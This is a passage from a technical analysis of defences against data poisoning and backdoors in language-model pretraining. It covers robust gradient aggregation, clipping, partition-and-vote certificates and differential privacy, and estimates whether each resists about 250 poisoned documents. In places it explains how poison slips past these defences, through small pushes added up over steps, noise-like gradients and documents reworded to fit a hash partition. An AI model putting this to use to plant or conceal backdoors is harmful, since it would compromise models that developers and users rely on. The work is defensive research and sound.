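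The guarantees also depend on how noisy the honest gradients are. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 gradients when f of them are bad, and Blanchard and colleagues' proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise. With 2,000 gradients and one bad one, their formula requires the true gradient to be about 63 times as long as the typical error of a single gradient. Gradients from single stretches of text are probably far less accurate than that.

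### From faulty machines to poisoned documents

Someone who poisons web text can influence the gradients only through the documents they write, because the developer's own machines compute the gradients. Any poisoned data set therefore amounts to an attack on the gradients, but it is less obvious that poisoned data can reproduce every such attack.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data poisoning can match a gradient attack in one setting. Several users each train a personal model and contribute to a shared one, the losses are convex, and any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they want. If an attacker could steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge to a fixed value, then some data set would steer it as close to that target as the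 attacker likes. The proof first finds a personal model that would produce the required gradient, then labels enough data with that model for training to recover it.

The data set in the theorem may be large. For linear regression one example is enough, but its features have to grow in proportion to the number of users N, and its label in proportion to N². An attacker who keeps the features at an ordinary size needs on the order of N² examples. Similarly, in the classical proofs a fixed number of bad points is enough only if they can be extreme.

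The theorem does not cover deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its output, so the data do not determine a single correct set of parameters. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if all the other layers stay fixed. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) experimented with whole networks and reduced image classifiers to random guessing with as little as 1% poison, but their attacker could design new poison at every training step.

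Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) note in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the 2022 proof also assumes the server uses a plain average. They studied a robust rule that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance, and asked how much changing one honest example can alter the trained model's loss. This sensitivity affects how well the model does on new data. With convex losses, f workers with poisoned data increase the sensitivity by order f/(n − f). If f is at least a third of n, Byzantine workers can increase it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)), which is larger. Byzantine workers can react to what the honest workers send, whereas poisoned data are fixed in advance and always produce genuine gradients of the loss. A defence proved against Byzantine workers therefore also covers poisoned documents, though some Byzantine attacks may be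 impossible with documents.

### One sequence in two thousand

We can estimate how many poisoned sequences a robust rule would have to handle per batch in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run. For illustration, we assume that each batch has 4 million tokens, split into about 2,000 sequences. The 260 billion tokens then take 65,000 steps. The 250 poisoned documents are each about as long as a sequence, so they affect roughly 250 steps, or 0.4% of the total. An affected batch usually contains one poisoned sequence, which is 0.05% of the batch. The chance that some batch in the run contains two is about 40%.

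No batch comes close to the median's breakdown point, which would take about 1,000 bad sequences to reach. In 99.6% of steps there is no poison to remove.

The damage comes from adding up small pushes. Suppose again that a poisoned gradient differs from the average clean one by at most R. One poisoned sequence then shifts the average of a batch of B sequences by at most R/B. With learning rate η, m of them move the parameters by a total of at most

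η · m · R / B.

Unlike the earlier bound mR/N, this bound does not include the corpus size, because it adds up the separate steps. It ignores any clean steps that undo the poison's effect, so it is most relevant in directions where clean data do not counteract the poison. It is consistent with Souly and colleagues' hypothesis that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive steps. A larger batch does not necessarily help, because developers often raise the learning rate with the batch size.

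Boudou and colleagues' bounds contain the same distinction. When the losses are merely convex, the poison's contribution is proportional to the number of steps times the poisoned share. If the poison count is fixed, a corpus ten times larger requires ten times the steps but has a tenth of the poisoned share, so the product stays the same. When the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in every direction and clean data always oppose the poison's effect, the contribution depends only on the share, so it shrinks as the corpus grows. These bounds concern performance on new data, but the same reasoning applies to backdoors.

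How a robust rule treats a single poisoned sequence depends on the clean gradients in the same batch. The table gives an invented example of two parameters in a batch of 2,000.

| Parameter | Clean gradients | Poisoned gradient | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only for the trigger | All zero | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Shared with ordinary text | Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

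In the first parameter, the median and a trimmed mean that drops even one value at each end both block the poison completely. In the second, the median lets slightly more of the poison through than the mean does, because a moderate value moves the median as far as an extreme one would.

Now suppose the model has 13 billion parameters of the shared type. Every poisoned gradient has the same pattern of +1s and −1s, which makes it about as long as a clean gradient, and the clean gradients vary independently around zero. If we add up the batch averages over the whole run, the poison contributes 0.125 to each parameter, while random variation comes to about 5.7, so looking at parameters one at a time would not reveal the poison. Along the direction of the pattern, however, the poison's contributions combine to 0.125 · √(13 billion), or about 14,000, while the random variation is still about 5.7.

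This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real gradients are far from independent and clean training would counteract part of the movement. It still shows that a push can be too small to notice in any one parameter and yet be large overall. The filter from high-dimensional statistics can detect such shared directions only when a batch contains several outliers, and here there is usually one outlier per batch.

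### Robust steps and a robust run

An attacker with more poison could exploit the noise deliberately. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that no rule that uses only the current step's gradients can prevent this. Let δ be the share of bad workers, σ² the variance of the honest gradients, and μ the minimum curvature of the loss. For any rule without memory, there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible one by an amount of order

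δσ²/μ,

however long training continues. The attackers send gradients that look like ordinary noise but always lean the same way. Medians, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all lack memory, so the result applies to all of them.

The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) bad workers after t steps, or about 48 for 65,000 steps. It therefore doesn't cover a batch with a single poisoned sequence, but it shows why robust averaging at each step is not enough to protect training.

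Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ.

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 steps. The noise in the honest workers' gradients mostly cancels out, so attackers who consistently push in one direction start to stand out. The server then combines the workers' running averages with a robust rule. In tests on small photographs with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the experiments, and against the two attacks designed to hide in the noise, it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

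This works only if the same workers are bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the bad inputs can change from step to step, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. The bad inputs normally do change in pretraining, because the model usually sees each document about once, so there is no history of a document's gradients to average.

Developers could keep running averages for websites instead. Hoang discusses a related scheme in which training combines one gradient per source, so security depends on how many bad sources the developer accepts rather than how many documents those sources supply. Like grouping documents by source, keeping these averages would help only if the attacker's documents came from a few sites.

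The single-step guarantee for centred clipping is too loose to be useful here. If at most 10% of the inputs are bad and the starting guess is good, the expected squared error is at most about 4,000 · δρ², where δ is the fraction of bad inputs and ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. At one poisoned sequence in 2,000, this bound is 2ρ², which is worse than the guarantee for picking one honest gradient at random. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small, and the method does much better in their experiments than the bound guarantees.

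### Clipping the batch or clipping each example

Developers already clip gradients in pretraining, but usually only after averaging them. If g is the average gradient of the batch, they replace it with

g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Clipping the averaged gradient keeps a single step from being too large, but it does not limit how much of the step comes from one example. Suppose 1,999 clean gradients have length 1 and all point the same way, and one poisoned gradient has length 10,000 and is at right angles to them. The average has a component of about 1 in the clean direction and 5 in the poisoned one. Clipping the average to length 1 reduces these to 0.20 and 0.98, so the step still points mostly in the poisoned direction. Clipping each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging gives 0.9995 and 0.0005 instead.

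Per-example clipping helps only if poisoned gradients are unusually long, and often they are. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) plot gradients from several attacks on image and language models, and the poisoned ones are clear outliers. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares attacks by gradient length and direction, and predicts that attacks on general accuracy will produce long gradients that point directly against the clean ones.

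Backdoors in text need not produce unusually long gradients. Souly and colleagues' nonsense documents might, because random tokens remain hard to predict even after the model has learned to expect them. A fluent document that links a file path to a command would probably have a gradient of ordinary length, which clipping would leave unchanged. Lowering the limit C until it affected such documents would also shorten most clean gradients. Differentially private training also clips each example's gradient, but then adds random noise.

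### When each honest example says little

Hoang proved that robust rules can also fail because a model has too many parameters. The theorem concerns a linear model with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones, trained with per-example clipping or the geometric median. The honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. If

D ≥ 169 · H²/P²,

then for any target weights the attacker can almost certainly choose P examples that make the robust gradient zero at the target. Training that reaches the target then stays there. Solving for the poison gives P/H ≥ 13/√D. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, 1.69 million parameters are enough.

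To attack linear regression trained with the geometric median, the attacker draws ordinary-looking features x and labels them with the target model, y = α·x. At the target model these examples have no error, so their gradients are zero. The geometric median of all the gradients is then also zero if the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, add up to a vector no longer than P, the number of poisoned examples.

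That sum is short because the number of dimensions, D, is large. An honest gradient points along its example's features, which have a random direction. A random vector of length 1 in D dimensions has a component of only about 1/√D along any fixed direction. The expected contribution of H honest examples is therefore at most 12H/√D instead of H, and allowing for chance raises the 12 to 13. The poisoned examples' gradients can all point in the same direction, so each poisoned example can offset on the order of √D honest ones. The same argument applies with clipping, except that each poisoned example contributes up to the clipping limit.

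The theorem has gaps even for linear models. Training will not necessarily reach a point where the gradient is zero. This is not a serious problem for linear regression with clipping, because clipping each gradient is equivalent to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which is convex, so any such point is a minimum. However, the theorem's proof for logistic regression with clipping relies on the same mistaken step as Hoang's claim that one example can control a logistic regression.

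The formula does not cover a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 156 million documents, because the theorem requires H to be at least 6,272 · D · ln D, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ honest examples. Ignoring that requirement, the formula would give a required share of 0.011%, or about 18,000 documents, about 70 times Souly and colleagues' 250. For smaller data sets, Hoang gives the condition P ≥ 728 · √(H · ln D), which comes to about 44 million documents, more than a quarter of the corpus.

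The theorem gives an amount of poison sufficient to control every parameter, which is a far larger aim than installing one behaviour, so neither figure shows how much a backdoor needs. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose any features and that honest features have no preferred direction, whereas text is highly structured. In both versions the amount of poison grows in proportion to the amount of honest data, H, or to its square root, so the theorem does not predict a constant poison count.

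Hoang states that the theorem does not apply to neural networks, but suggests informally that a similar result might. For classifiers, the threshold for D would be multiplied by the number of classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 13 billion parameters, this would raise the required share from 0.011% to about 3.6%, if the factor of 169 stayed the same. Hoang expects the true threshold to be harder to reach, because gradients in real networks do not point in random directions.

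In Hoang's experiments with linear models, the trimmed mean failed badly with two poisoned inputs out of 5,002. Adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, and the best number of parameters fell as the amount of poison rose. These attacks changed the gradients directly at every step, so they probably overstate what fixed poisoned documents could do. They also aimed to damage the whole model rather than implant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents implanted backdoors about equally well in models of all the sizes they tested, which gives no sign that extra parameters make backdoors easier to implant, although they did not test robust averaging rules.

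### Rare data look like poison

Robust rules work best when honest gradients resemble each other. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) cites several proofs that learning can be made secure if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. Text does not fit this description, because honest people may complete a sentence such as "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names.

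They give a short proof that such diversity limits every rule. Take 99 gradients of −1 and one of +1, and suppose that exactly one of the 100 is bad. If the +1 is bad, the honest mean is −1. If one of the others is bad, the honest mean is about −0.98. The data are the same in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.01 in one of them. In general, with f bad inputs among N and honest gradients of length up to Δ, no rule can guarantee an error below

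f · Δ / (N − f).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to be of order √d for a model with d parameters. They calculate that, with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million. Farhadkhani and colleagues used their equivalence theorem to derive a similar limit for poisoned data in their setting with personal models.

The limit is much lower for 250 poisoned documents in 156 million. With 13 billion parameters, the unavoidable error is about 0.18 if each parameter's gradient has a spread of 1. That is tiny for a vector with 13 billion entries, but it is about 2,000 times the random error of the overall mean in any one direction, and in the worst case the attacker chooses the direction. The limit still falls in proportion to the poisoned share, so diversity alone cannot explain why a constant number of documents is enough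 to implant a behaviour.

Robust rules can also do harm when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits after making each class half as common as the one before. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two and reached about 75% accuracy, although there were no bad workers. The gradients for rare digits were so far from the rest that these rules excluded them. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

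Language is probably worse in this respect, because so much of it is rare words, names and facts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of language gradients follow a power law, with a few very long ones. When data are skewed, the median can be a wrong estimate of the mean however much data there is. In one of Karimireddy and colleagues' examples, the mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26.

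Filtering each batch separately loses more knowledge than necessary. Suppose 10,000 documents out of 156 million state a certain fact. A batch of 2,000 contains 0.13 of them on average, and rarely more than one. If the model stored the fact in parameters that no other text used, a median or trimmed mean would discard it every time. The cautious rule described earlier, which compared counts over the whole corpus, would lose only facts with 250 documents or fewer. A median would block the trigger in the first parameter of the table above, but it would block a great deal of knowledge in the same way.

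### Memory, tests and decentralised training

Training software can compute a plain average from a running total, discarding each gradient after adding it, but a median or trimmed mean needs all the values. For 13 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one gradient takes 26 gigabytes, and a batch of 2,000 would take 52 terabytes at every step. Per-example clipping needs much less memory because it can process gradients one at a time, but computing them separately is usually slower than computing only their average.

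Computing time is a fairly small obstacle for Krum, because comparing every pair of gradients in the batch takes only about a sixth as many operations as computing the gradients. The comparisons take about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and computing the gradients takes about 3 × 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

Developers could save memory by averaging the gradients on each of, say, 64 machines and then applying a robust rule to the 64 averages. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that this method reduces the error that faulty machines can cause. Its error bound for the trimmed mean is of order α/√n + 1/√(nm), where α is the share of bad machines, n the number of examples on each and m the number of machines. But a poisoned document would be only one of about 31 sequences on its machine, so the machine's average would look even less unusual than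 the document's own gradient.

Lee and colleagues made one of the stronger methods much faster. Their algorithm removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance, as the filter does, but its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of gradients times the number of parameters. In tests with over 8,000 dimensions, it was more than 300 times faster than the older filter. It countered all ten attacks they tried on image and language models, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. They caution that an attack could reach its goal without shifting any single step much, and a few hundred scattered documents might do that. Attackers can also design poison for a particular robust rule, as Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) showed in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*.

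*GradSentry* (2026) screens fine-tuning data by scoring each example's gradient on its own instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. It found all the poison at every share tested, from 1% to 90%. When at most 5% of the data were poisoned, its average F1 score was 82%. Since it found all the poison, that score means roughly three in ten of the flagged examples were clean. Methods that cluster examples did much worse at these low shares because there were too few poisoned examples to form a stable group. GradSentry might also work at the far lower shares found in pretraining, since each score does not depend on other examples, but it was not tested below 1%.

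Robust aggregation is better suited to decentralised pretraining, where separate organisations or volunteers contribute computing power and do not fully trust each other. Each participant sends one gradient per step, so memory is less of a problem. Participants also stay for many steps, so momentum can expose an attacker who consistently pushes the model in one direction. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which would stop an attacker from returning under new names.

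Boudou and colleagues add that cryptographic proofs could let participants show that they computed their gradients correctly from data they had committed to, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then only poison its data, but the proofs would not detect the poison. If the participants all draw on the same poisoned web corpus, honest ones will send poisoned gradients too, and a robust rule will have no dishonest minority to exclude.

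## Can splitting the data or adding noise guarantee resistance to a given number of documents?

The guarantees for robust averaging cover single steps or simplified training problems. None of them shows that a finished language model will resist 250 poisoned documents. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. Certificates can cover neural networks because they don't depend on the details of training, only on a limit to how much any one document can affect the result. A developer can impose that limit by training many models on separate data or by adding noise.

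### Partition and vote

The simplest method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example itself, and use it to put the example into one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.
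4. Halve the winner's lead over the runner-up and round down. An attacker who adds or removes that many examples cannot change the answer.

An added example goes into one part, so it affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two votes. If 60 of 100 models choose one answer and 20 choose another, switching 20 votes only produces a tie. The certificate is therefore 20 if ties go to the original winner and 19 if they don't. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

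A document's hash must not depend on the other documents. If a developer instead assigned documents to parts in rotation, one extra document could move every later document to a different part and affect all the models.

The certificate also holds for inputs that contain a trigger, where it shows that the models' joint answer is the same as it would have been without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger does not already mislead models trained on clean data.

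Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of added or removed images for which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified answer.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
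| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2. Adding models raises this ceiling, but each model has less data and the models' predictions agree less. The certified number rose for the digits, which are easy to learn from few examples, but fell for the photographs and traffic signs.

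### Overlapping parts and random samples

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes Finite Aggregation, which uses each example to train several models. It splits the data into kd small parts, sends each part to d different models, and trains kd models instead of k. Each model still learns from about 1/k of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models. But the certificate can now depend on which models those are, because the attacker gains nothing by poisoning models that already vote for the attacker's answer. This raised the share of test images with a certified correct answer by up to 3.05 percentage points for the digits, 3.87 for the photographs and 4.77 for the traffic signs.

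Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. In 2020, Jia, Cao and Gong used this old technique to certify predictions against poisoning. Their certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on vote shares estimated from a limited number of models. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned images and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and 25% respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%, although they allowed for a somewhat more general attacker.

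Wang and colleagues show that, if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, partition-and-vote methods using the most data-efficient learner are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### 501 small models

To withstand 250 documents that all land in different parts, a developer needs at least 501 models, even if every vote is unanimous. Splitting Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, of 260 billion tokens, among 501 models gives each about 0.52 billion tokens. If the winning lead is smaller, the developer needs more models. The table shows how many for several leads, as a share of all votes, and adds a corpus of 15 trillion tokens for comparison.

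| Winner's lead | Models needed | Tokens per model, 260 billion in total | Tokens per model, 15 trillion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 0.52 billion | 30 billion |
| 80% | 627 | 0.41 billion | 24 billion |
| 40% | 1,253 | 0.21 billion | 12 billion |
| 20% | 2,505 | 0.10 billion | 6 billion |

Answering a question with 501 models of 13 billion parameters takes 501 times as much computation as with one. Training them takes about as much as training one on the whole corpus, because each document goes to only one model. A developer could reduce the computation per answer by shrinking the models, but every vote would then come from a very weak model. At 20 tokens per parameter, each would have 26 million parameters. Together they would have about 13 billion, so an answer would take about as much computation as one from the original model.

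Voting corrects mistakes that differ from model to model, which is how digit classifiers with 49.5% accuracy reached 93.4% together, but it cannot give the ensemble an ability that nearly all the models lack. It also discards rare knowledge, because a fact stated in 20 documents reaches at most 20 of the 501 models.

With a larger corpus of 15 trillion tokens, each of the 501 models could have 1.5 billion parameters. That is enough for a usable language model, though one far weaker than a single model trained on all the data. The attacker's 250 documents would still affect at most 250 of the 501 models.

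The certificate is also very conservative, because it counts a model as compromised if it was trained on even one poisoned document. If 100 documents were too few to implant the nonsense backdoor in these smaller models, as they were in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, an attacker would need more than 100 in each of 251 parts, or over 25,000 in total. Even then, poisoned models that each produced different random tokens would split their votes, so the remaining clean models might still win.

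Keeping the hash secret would also help a little. An attacker who knows the hash can reword each document until it lands in a part of its own. If the attacker doesn't know it, 250 documents would fall into about 197 different parts on average.

### Voting on text

Voting on text is harder than voting on labels because each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to text. In its token-by-token version, the models vote on the next token, add the winner to the text and vote again. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. In another version, each model writes a short phrase and the models vote on whole phrases. This requires less coordination, but models that express the same meaning in different words split the vote.

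An attacker who changes "The" to "A" has changed the output without doing any harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where the output cannot change at all, from validity, where a particular harmful output cannot win. In an invented example, 300 of 500 models vote for one answer, 180 for a second and 20 for a harmful third. An attacker can make the second answer win by switching 61 votes, but must switch 148 to make the harmful one win, because it has to overtake both of the others.

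They tested this by splitting preference data into 20 parts and training a copy of the same language model on each. The table shows the results for a model with about one billion parameters. "Run-off" refers to *Run-Off Election* (2023), a method that holds a second vote between the two leading answers.

| Poisoned examples | First token certified, plain vote | First token certified, run-off | Certified tokens from the start, plain vote | Certified tokens from the start, run-off |
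|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100.0% | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Guarantees of complete stability thus cover only a few words, while guarantees of validity extend further. The plain vote could rule out a chosen harmful response for about 21 tokens on average with one poisoned example, and for about 9 tokens with nine poisoned examples.

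Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data. Poison on that scale reaches all 20 parts, so no certificate applies, but voting reduced the attack's success. In the most successful case, it fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training, because they trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voting models for 250 to keep the total computation equal.

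### Splitting only the fine-tuning data

The method is much more practical when the developer trusts the pretrained model and only has to protect a smaller data set. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools and split them into 500 parts of 100. They trained a separate adapter on each part. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model, which in this case had a billion parameters. Training and deploying all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

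For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make another valid tool call win the vote, close to the maximum of 250. That is well above the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, though on a different task. The joint vote chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another increased the time per request from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Adapting only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

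The models are nearly unanimous partly because they all started from the same original model. Five hundred identical copies of that model would always agree, and no fine-tuning data could change their answers, just as no data can change the output of an estimator that always returns 7. The certificate therefore has to be read together with the accuracy, which shows that the adapters did learn from their data. The certificate also does not cover pretraining. If the original model had a backdoor, all 500 copies would inherit it and could vote unanimously for the answer it triggers.

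Splitting the data is also promising for classifiers that filter or label data. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change labels but not images. All the models could then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels had to be split. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 90.3%, and the certified number rose from 5 added or removed images to 124 changed labels. A developer could train 501 small classifiers on features from a trusted language model and let them vote on which documents to keep for pretraining. The developer would compute the features only once per document, so the extra votes would take little compute. But the certificate would cover only the classifiers' decisions, and a poisoned document that the classifiers correctly rated as well written would still enter the corpus.

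### Splitting by website

Levine and Feizi's proof holds for any hash that depends only on the example. If a developer stores each document with its web address, the hash can use the website's name alone. All documents from one site then go to the same part, and the certificate applies to a number of websites instead of documents. An attacker with 250 documents on ten sites could affect at most ten models. A unanimous vote of 21 models would withstand this, and with the 260-billion-token corpus, each model would train on about 12 billion tokens.

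Like the other defences based on provenance, this fails if the attacker uses 250 sites. The guarantee is also weaker when other sites republish a poisoned page, because the page then reaches several parts. A large encyclopedia would go to a single model, so the other 20 would learn its contents only from copies and quotations elsewhere. Spreading trusted sites over all the models would solve this, but the guarantee would no longer cover those sites. Nobody seems to have tested any version of this defence in pretraining.

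### Noise that hides a single example

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example without splitting the data. Researchers developed it to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's data was used. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

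Here ε_DP limits how much one example can multiply the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small additional change allowed in that probability. ε_DP is unrelated to the contamination fraction ε. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise, which makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether any particular example was in the training data.

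The set S can consist of all models that contain a certain backdoor. If clean training would produce such a model with probability p, one poisoned example can raise that probability to at most e^(ε_DP) · p + δ. For a group of examples, one applies the inequality repeatedly, changing one example at a time. This property is called group privacy. After m examples, the limit is

e^(m·ε_DP) · p + δ · (e^(m·ε_DP) − 1) / (e^(ε_DP) − 1).

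Protection of ε_DP for one example thus becomes m·ε_DP for m examples, and because this is an exponent, the guarantee weakens very quickly as m grows. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) gives the same limit from the attacker's side. It defines the attacker's cost as a measure of how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. When δ is zero, reducing the expected cost by a factor of τ requires at least (ln τ)/ε_DP poisoned examples.

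### VaultGemma's guarantee ends at 13 sequences

Google's VaultGemma team trained a billion-parameter language model using this principle from the first step of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives its guarantee as ε_DP ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The next table applies the formula with these values to a backdoor that never arises from clean training and to one that arises by chance once in a million training runs.

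| Poisoned sequences | Highest possible probability, if never by chance | Highest possible probability, if one in a million by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.002% | No limit |
| 12 | 46% | No limit |
| 13 | No limit | No limit |

For 13 or more sequences, the formula gives values above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. For 250 sequences, the factor e^(m·ε_DP) is e^500, or about 10^217. Keeping that factor at 100 would require an ε_DP of about 0.018, roughly a hundredth of VaultGemma's value.

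The guarantee also applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than to documents. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so each would typically span two or three sequences, and 250 of them would span about 660. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee.

Even this limited protection required a lot of computation and reduced the model's performance. Each step averaged about 518,000 sequences so that the noise would not drown out the useful signal. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through its 13-trillion-token data set. It still answered only 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The team compares its overall performance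 to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. If the noise hides facts that appear in few documents, we would expect a large loss on factual questions.

### The true limit is higher

The group privacy formula uses only ε_DP and δ, so it doesn't account for how training samples the data. Each batch is a small random sample and rarely contains several poisoned sequences. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) analyses the sampling and the group together. In one of its examples, the generic formula used up a privacy budget of ε_DP = 8 in fewer than 200 training steps, while the joint analysis stayed within it for eight full passes through the data. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) also derives a refined bound for groups under sampling.

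A rough estimate for VaultGemma, made here for illustration, shows how much this could help. Let q be the chance that a given sequence is in a batch, T the number of steps, and σ the standard deviation of the noise relative to the clipping length. If we treat the whole run as a single measurement with normally distributed noise, m poisoned sequences can shift the result by at most about

m · q · √( T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

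standard deviations. With VaultGemma's published settings (σ = 0.614, T = 100,000 and q of about 0.00004), this comes to 0.047 · m. An event with a probability of one in a million lies 4.75 standard deviations out in the tail of a normal distribution. Fifty poisoned sequences can move it to 2.4, where the probability is 0.8%. With 100 sequences the limit is about 47%, and with 250 it is practically 100%. A better analysis might therefore extend the guarantee from a handful of sequences to several dozen, but not to 250 documents.

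The actual resistance could be greater still, because all these limits assume the worst possible attack. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of differentially private learner, and their attacks achieved less than the theory allowed. VaultGemma's developers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training texts and detected no memorised continuations, while all the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some text. The VaultGemma test is only indirect evidence, because reciting a text is a different task from learning an association from 250 documents.

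In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) give a direct measurement for backdoors, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to classify 67,349 film-review excerpts as positive or negative. The attack inserted a rare string into some excerpts and gave them the attacker's chosen label. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε_DP = 8 | Private training, ε_DP = 1 |
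|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely blocked 67 poisoned records, although the group privacy bound guarantees nothing useful at that number. With ε_DP = 8, the bound allows just two records to multiply a probability by nearly nine million. Waheed and colleagues' claim that the pattern follows this bound is true only in the loose sense that protection weakens as the poison increases.

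The two privacy levels gave very similar attack success rates, even though one guarantee is far stronger. This suggests that much of the protection came from something they shared, most likely the clipping of each gradient. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that credits clipping alone. If that is right, a developer might get much of the benefit with less noise. Under the weaker guarantee (ε_DP = 8), accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most about two percentage points, compared with almost eight at ε_DP = 1.

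These results do not settle what would happen in pretraining with 250 documents. The experiment tested nothing between 67 and 673 records and kept the data set the same size throughout, so it can't show whether the effect of poisoning under private training depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share.

### Combining samples and noise

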